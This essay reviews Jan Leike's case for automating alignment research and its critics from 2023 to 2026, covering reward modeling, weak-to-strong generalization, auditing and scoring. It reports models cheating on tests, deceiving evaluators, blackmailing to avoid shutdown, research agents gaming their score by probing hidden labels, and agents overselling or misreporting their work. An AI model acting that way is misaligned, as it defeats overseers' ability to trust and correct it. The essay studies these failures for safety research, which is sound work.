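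Participants were asked whether so many bad proposals would survive a week of scrutiny by a top researcher, and they accepted that the number would shrink with more time. One suggested that 2^300 proposals would look good enough in a training loop, 2^200 would still look good after Christiano had thought for a month, and 2^150 would after five years. By this estimate, only one in 2^50 of the proposals left after five years would work.

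These numbers are invented, and the argument also assumes that the AI system in effect picks at random from everything persuasive. The commenter who proposed the numbers did not think people work that way, because an honest researcher reaches only a tiny part of the persuasive set, and most of that part is true. A defender objected that a counting argument would apply just as well to human researchers, however able or honest, and so missed the point. He agreed that fooling people is easier than doing good work when evaluations are short, but expected good work to quickly become easier in long evaluations where well-informed critics point out holes. The critic replied that people can trust a human's proposal partly because they understand how humans think, and that an AI system could more easily fake human-looking reasoning. Both accepted that the quality of evaluation was a crux of their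 disagreement.

Not training the system on reviewers' approval at all would also help. One participant suggested having it imitate existing alignment research instead, which would create no new pressure to fool anyone. But imitation gives up the advantage Leike wants from RRM, which is that the system can find its own way to do better work than people.

### The example of cryptography

Leike said that if people couldn't evaluate proposals, it would be hard to convince them of good ones. Another commenter countered that the danger was instead that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the history of cryptography as evidence. A defender replied that recognizing a good encryption scheme, or a successful attack on one, is plainly easier than inventing it.

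The commenter then asked how to count the work that went into AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers spent years learning what makes a cipher good, largely by discovering the attacks it must withstand. Given that knowledge, designing AES may have taken about a tenth as much effort. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure. On this view, most of the work went into learning how to evaluate ciphers, and alignment researchers have yet to do the equivalent work in their own field.

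A case in 2026 gave both sides some support. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. In July, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The experts had missed a serious weakness, but they could recognize it once the AI had found it. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought this was the best possible time for AI to become good at such attacks, because the field is still choosing its new algorithms.

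HAWK's weakness was unintentional, however. A system trying to deceive its reviewers would look for flaws that their AI assistant would also miss.

### How often reviewers can afford to be wrong

In the same exchange, Leike distinguished two versions of his claim. In the strong version, unaided people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, ordinary RLHF would be enough to align the automated researcher. Leike thought it unlikely, though he did not rule it out for the first useful systems. He defended the weaker version, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

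He added that it matters much more to avoid accepting bad proposals than to catch every good one. An invented example shows why. Suppose a system writes 100,000 proposals, 1 in 1,000 is good, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones:

| Share of bad proposals that reviewers accept | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | About 8% |
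| 0.01% | 90 | About 10 | About 90% |

If reviewers reject too many good proposals, the lab can generate more. That doesn't help if reviewers approve bad proposals, because with ten times as many proposals they would approve ten times as many bad ones.

To get from the first row to the second, AI assistance would have to expose 99 of every 100 bad proposals that reviewers would otherwise accept. In Saunders and colleagues' 2022 experiment, labelers who saw critiques caught more of the planted flaws but still missed over half. Current models are much stronger, but the required improvement is also much larger. Two reviewers who each accept 1% of bad proposals could reach 0.01% together only if their mistakes were independent, and a proposal that training has made persuasive will probably fool both.

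Leike's weaker claim can therefore be true while the plan fails, because the claim only compares two abilities and the plan also needs a low rate of error. People with AI help could be much better at judging research than at producing it and still accept mostly bad proposals. William, another commenter, thought AI help could keep people from being fooled, but considered it an open question how well it would work and how soon over-optimization would defeat it. He hoped models would contribute enough to alignment before then.

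### Obfuscated arguments and latent knowledge

Even a capable and honest assistant may be unable to show people what is wrong with an answer. The obfuscated arguments problem, from research on debate, arises when a dishonest debater can defend a false answer that an honest opponent cannot refute. Suppose a debater falsely claims that an enormous number is prime. To refute this directly, the opponent has to name a divisor, which may take far too long to find. Yet fast statistical tests can reveal that the number is not prime without finding a divisor.

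Leike replied that people can learn how such a test works and accept its result as evidence. One simple test uses Fermat's little theorem. If N is prime and a is a whole number that is not a multiple of N, then a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 15 and a = 2, dividing 2^14 = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. An assistant could explain the theorem and show the remainder.

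Leike accepted the broader point that RRM will not work well on tasks that are no easier to evaluate than to do. He saw no reason to think that RRM or debate would scale indefinitely, but he only needed them to work for alignment research.

A harder case, from work on eliciting latent knowledge, is a model that is right but cannot explain why. For example, a system might predict biological processes very accurately without being able to explain them, and use this ability to design a drug. An equally capable assistant could not tell people whether the drug is safe, and a clinical trial might miss side effects that take many years to appear. Leike agreed that RRM would fail here, unless it were practical to train the system on real-world outcomes.

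Leike's general answer was to reject work that comes without evidence. If a model writes code that relies on its "intuition" that a number is prime, the assistant can point out that there is no proof, and people can throw the code away whether the intuition is sound or the model is trying to sneak in a bug. This makes the method safer but wastes some good work, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Leike thought automated alignment research could tolerate even a large tax. He also hoped that tools for reading a model's internal states would reduce it, and he expected the hardest obstacles to alignment to lie elsewhere.

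The rule works only if people can tell that evidence is missing. They usually can with a mathematical claim, but conclusive evidence may not exist for a judgment about which research direction will succeed. A strict reviewer would then reject nearly every such judgment, and a lenient one would have to rely on how convincing the argument sounds. Leike has been less hopeful about philosophy for a similar reason. He could easily picture an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that is very persuasive and very hard to refute, but he doubted that preventing the most serious misalignment risks would require solving many new philosophical problems.

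## How Leike's case changed from 2023 to 2026

In 2022, Leike accepted that a reward model has to generalize from the outputs people judge to the rest, as long as the judged ones are a random sample of everything the system does. But in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he objected to relying on generalization for tasks that people don't evaluate at all. He called this "flying blind" because nobody would know whether the generalization was still working, possibly until far too late. A year later, he helped start a line of research on this kind of generalization.

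### Weak-to-strong generalization

Collin Burns, Leike and others at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the system it trains, as people would be with a superhuman model. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. A strong model trained on the small model's labels might learn to copy its mistakes. But the strong model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so the labels may only need to show it which task to do, and it could then outperform its supervisor.

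The experiment has three steps, which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Have the small model label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. This gives the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train the large model on correct answers instead. This gives the strong ceiling.

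The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the large model could reach 80%. If the large model reaches 70% with the small model's labels, the PGR is (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5. If it reaches only 62%, the PGR is 0.1.

On standard language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap, but on reward modeling with ChatGPT preference data, they usually recovered about 10%. The team also tried rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even when it disagreed with its supervisor. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), GPT-4 trained this way with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but the method did not work on the preference data.

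Leike cared about the reward modeling task, and he took its poor result as some evidence that RLHF will not scale. If people become weak supervisors, training on their labels could leave much of a strong model's ability unused. He called this reasoning by analogy, because people are different from small models. OpenAI noted that future models may imitate human errors more easily than current models imitate a smaller model's errors, which could make the problem worse.

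### Two methods that can check each other

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike explained how the new work fitted his older plan. Either approach would be enough if it worked perfectly, but he expected to use both. In the most direct combination, people compare outputs with AI help, as in RRM, and the strongest available model is then trained on their judgments to serve as the reward model. AI help makes the labels more accurate, and weak-to-strong generalization is supposed to make up for the remaining errors. The team had not yet studied how well such a reward model would resist over-optimization.

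Leike also suggested using one method to validate the other. A lab could train a system with scalable oversight, then score it with a reward model that had generalized from unaided human labels. Or it could train the system against that reward model and have people use an AI assistant to look for problems. Either way, if one method failed, the two might give conflicting results.

He still disliked depending on generalization alone, which he called a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably detect when people could no longer check it, and he called that moment "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". He proposed combining many consistency checks. A model's answers should agree with its own critiques, with its answers to the same question asked another way, and with what researchers can read from its internal states. A model that passes every check is either honest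 or "an incredibly consistent liar", and each added check means such a liar would have to be more capable.

The post also contains Leike's only estimate of how far beyond human level these methods must work. He used effective pretraining compute as a rough measure of capability. His target, which he called an educated guess, was models with up to 10,000 times as much of it as a human-level model (four orders of magnitude). Weak-to-strong generalization might cover one order of magnitude and the advantage of evaluation over generation one or two, which would leave one or two for scalable oversight. The figure for evaluation has some support from InstructGPT, whose raters were better at judging answers than at writing them by an amount equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude. But those raters judged answers to everyday requests, and nobody has measured the same advantage for alignment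 research.

### Measuring progress without a better judge

By July 2024 Leike had moved to Anthropic. In a talk that month, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he asked how researchers could tell whether any of these methods work. He reduced the problem to a yes-or-no question whose answer nobody has, such as whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long series of actions. Researchers usually get the answer by trying the thing out or by paying someone more expert, but trying it out can be dangerous, and eventually there will be no better expert to pay.

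Leike proposed planting flaws in answers, as his team had done in the critique experiments. An overseer who prefers the flawed answer to the original has made a measurable mistake, even if nobody knows how good the original was. A tougher version of this test trains a model to plant flaws that are as subtle and as serious as possible. The difficulty is making planted flaws resemble natural ones.

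He also reported an inconclusive result from OpenAI's work on code critics. Participants judged whether programs worked without running them, and their answers were checked against hidden test cases. Participants were more accurate on average with the critic's help, but the difference could have been noise. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". The accuracy of these judgments matters more for RRM than the number of bugs found, because the reward model learns from the judgments.

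Another experiment, on grade-school math problems, went better. It trained an "honest" model to convince a small verifier of correct solutions and a "sneaky" model to convince it of wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. When the team trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. But legibility reduced performance, since the honest model solved far fewer problems than Leike thought it could.

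Leike ended by claiming that researchers who could get models to use their full abilities would also have solved much of the problem of deception, and he expected his audience to disagree. A monitor working at full ability should catch bad behavior by an agent of similar size, provided that detecting such behavior is easier than producing it. The argument therefore depends on the disputed claim that evaluation is easier than generation, and applies it to adversarial settings, where Leike had been least sure of it.

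### "Alignment is not solved"

In January 2026 Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, which he subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He wrote that he had never been so optimistic about alignment.

A year earlier, Leike had been nervous because AI companies had begun using much more reinforcement learning to train models, with some worrying results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on test cases, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and most of these early models would blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Leike wrote an internal memo about these problems at Anthropic, which he later said "didn't age well".

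His main evidence for the improvement is automated auditing. One model, the auditor, gets a scenario to investigate and tries to get a target model to misbehave, and a third model judges the transcript. For example, the target may face an imminent shutdown that it can stop only by letting people come to harm. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Simple fixes had worked surprisingly well. Anthropic added some training data aimed at blackmail-type behavior, and the rate of that behavior was essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onward.

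A model might behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic found a dataset that made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognize tests and removed it. The model then recognized tests less often and misbehaved less, so Leike concluded that the effect of test recognition was small compared with the overall progress. He called auditing very imperfect but the best measure available.

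Auditing of this kind looks for dramatic misbehavior and can miss everyday faults. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt complains that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished work they haven't, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. These faults would do the most damage in an automated researcher.

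Leike described current alignment as "easy mode", since people can still read and understand what models produce. The hard problem begins when they can't, and he called it unsolved. He acknowledged in the post that his team had spent a good part of its 2025 scalable oversight research on hard "fuzzy" tasks without making much progress. Fuzzy tasks, unlike "crisp" ones, lack clear criteria for success; one example is working out what an experiment implies. The team did not know why it had made so little progress, but its best guess was that reasoning doesn't help with the particular fuzzy tasks for which it has labels, so its techniques had nothing to improve. If so, the failure is weak evidence about whether the techniques would work for research judgment, where reasoning presumably does help, and the team lacks the data to find out.

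Alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, which would seem to defeat the plan to automate it. Leike answered that researchers have made progress measurable in several areas. PGR measures progress on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, automated auditing measures the alignment of released models, and automated attacks measure how well safeguards hold. In other areas, people could write a scoring guide, let the system optimize against it and revise the guide when the system exploits it. A system with poor taste in research ideas could try many of them, keep the interesting results and replicate them. Leike also said that exercising taste takes up little of his team's time, and that Claude already wrote almost all of its research code and read most of its transcripts.

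In the post, Leike also raised the standard for the automated researcher. In 2022 he had wanted people to mistrust the system, but by 2026 he wanted a model that was as good as his team at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. He still expected people to follow its work, because alignment research is their own field.

### Automating research with a score

Leike and his colleagues soon tried this out. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the weak-to-strong problem, with PGR as the score. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. The gap is very large, even though the comparison favors the agents, which worked a combined 800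 hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

The methods worked less well in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was within noise.

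The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On math, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The team caught and disqualified these cases, but new tricks kept appearing after each fix. So people need to check how a system achieved its score, even when the score is crisp. Separately, one reader of Leike's January post doubted that PGR reflects the hard part of the problem at all.

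The trial supports the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. Anthropic also concluded that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Both can be true because, once machines produce the results, checking them can limit progress even if it takes less effort than producing them.

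An August 2026 follow-up, which did not involve Leike, moved closer to practical alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced them significantly. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that the team did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training.

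### Stretching scarce expert judgment

Fuzzy tasks have no score, so someone has to judge the work. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied fuzzy tasks that experts can judge well but only slowly, using a strong model in place of the expert. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for alignment experiments by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

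Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but took about 100,000 judgments. Ye and Benton treated those gains as the full gap. They then replaced the expert with a weak grader, a copy of the small model. Within a few hundred training steps, the small model was over-optimizing against this grader. To fix this, they stopped training, collected fresh written feedback from the expert, updated the grader and continued.

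| Grader | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback added to the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The expert's written reasons mattered. A grader trained only on the numerical scores broke down within 200 steps of every update. But for research plans, putting feedback in the prompt did no better than leaving the weak grader unchanged.

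This supports Leike's idea of collecting judgments from alignment researchers and training on them. But Ye and Benton used only two tasks and one or two runs per method. Their expert was also a model, Opus 4.5, whose approval defined success, so a plan that fooled it would have counted as good. The method makes good judgment easier to use, but it doesn't help where the expert is wrong.

### Errors that agree with each other

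One reader of *Alignment is not solved* thought the deeper danger was correlated error. Science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, with no independent group to catch it. People also can't check judgment calls separately, because even routine coding is full of them, such as what to plot and which pattern deserves attention.

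Leike agreed this was a worry. He expected a period in which people still evaluate the important results and can adjust the models' instructions to get around shared errors. He thought most of the small judgment calls don't matter much. He also named the lack of progress on fuzzy tasks as one of the plan's biggest weak points. Wen and colleagues' trial later illustrated the reader's point on a small scale. When the nine agents started without assigned directions, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

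Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop the objection at length in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the original debate proposal. They assume that the research agents are not trying to sabotage anything, and argue that the plan could still lead people to deploy a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe. Leike commented on the essay before publication.

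They are concerned with the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody can safely measure this directly, so researchers have to combine many indirect results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start at a 50% risk and have ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety are 2^10 to 1, and the risk is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption and the other nine add nothing to the first, the odds are 2 to 1, and the risk is 33%. Treating the papers as independent in that case would understate the risk by a factor of more than 300, even if each paper's own result were correct.

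People make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in research done by AI, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Replication, one of Leike's remedies for poor taste, would not help much if the replicating model tends to miss the same errors as the original.

They also doubt that RRM or debate can fill the gap. Some of the smaller judgments that both methods rely on will still be fuzzy, and experts may disagree about them, for instance about how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Dividing up the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, which nobody has established for this kind of research. The judgments about the parts then have to be combined. Debate does this well for a deductive argument, where one false step invalidates the conclusion, but neither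 method has a good way to combine probabilities that depend on each other.

Much of the disagreement is about how many mistakes are tolerable. Leike expects models to improve in small steps, so that safeguards can keep up, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a wider shift away from the view that alignment has to succeed on the first try. Bowkis and colleagues reply that trial and error works only when errors can be discovered safely, and that one overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone notices. They argue this without measuring how often it would happen, but their essay identifies a step in Leike's plan, combining evidence, that none of the critique experiments tested.

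### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers have no simple score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 in model usage for each. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

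The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agent proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its budget unused. GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different software setup, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

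Leike had written that taste takes up only a small fraction of his team's time. In this trial, mistakes in that small fraction were enough to ruin the papers, because a bad decision about what to test wasted all the competent engineering that followed.

The reviewing went better than the research. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agent to get AI reviews of its drafts, and none of the reviews, over dozens of rounds, recommended acceptance. They raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Here AI was better at evaluating fuzzy work than at producing it, as Leike's argument requires. But the experts knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and had an easy decision to make. Reviewers in Leike's plan would also face papers that are wrong but look right, and neither of these papers looked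 right.
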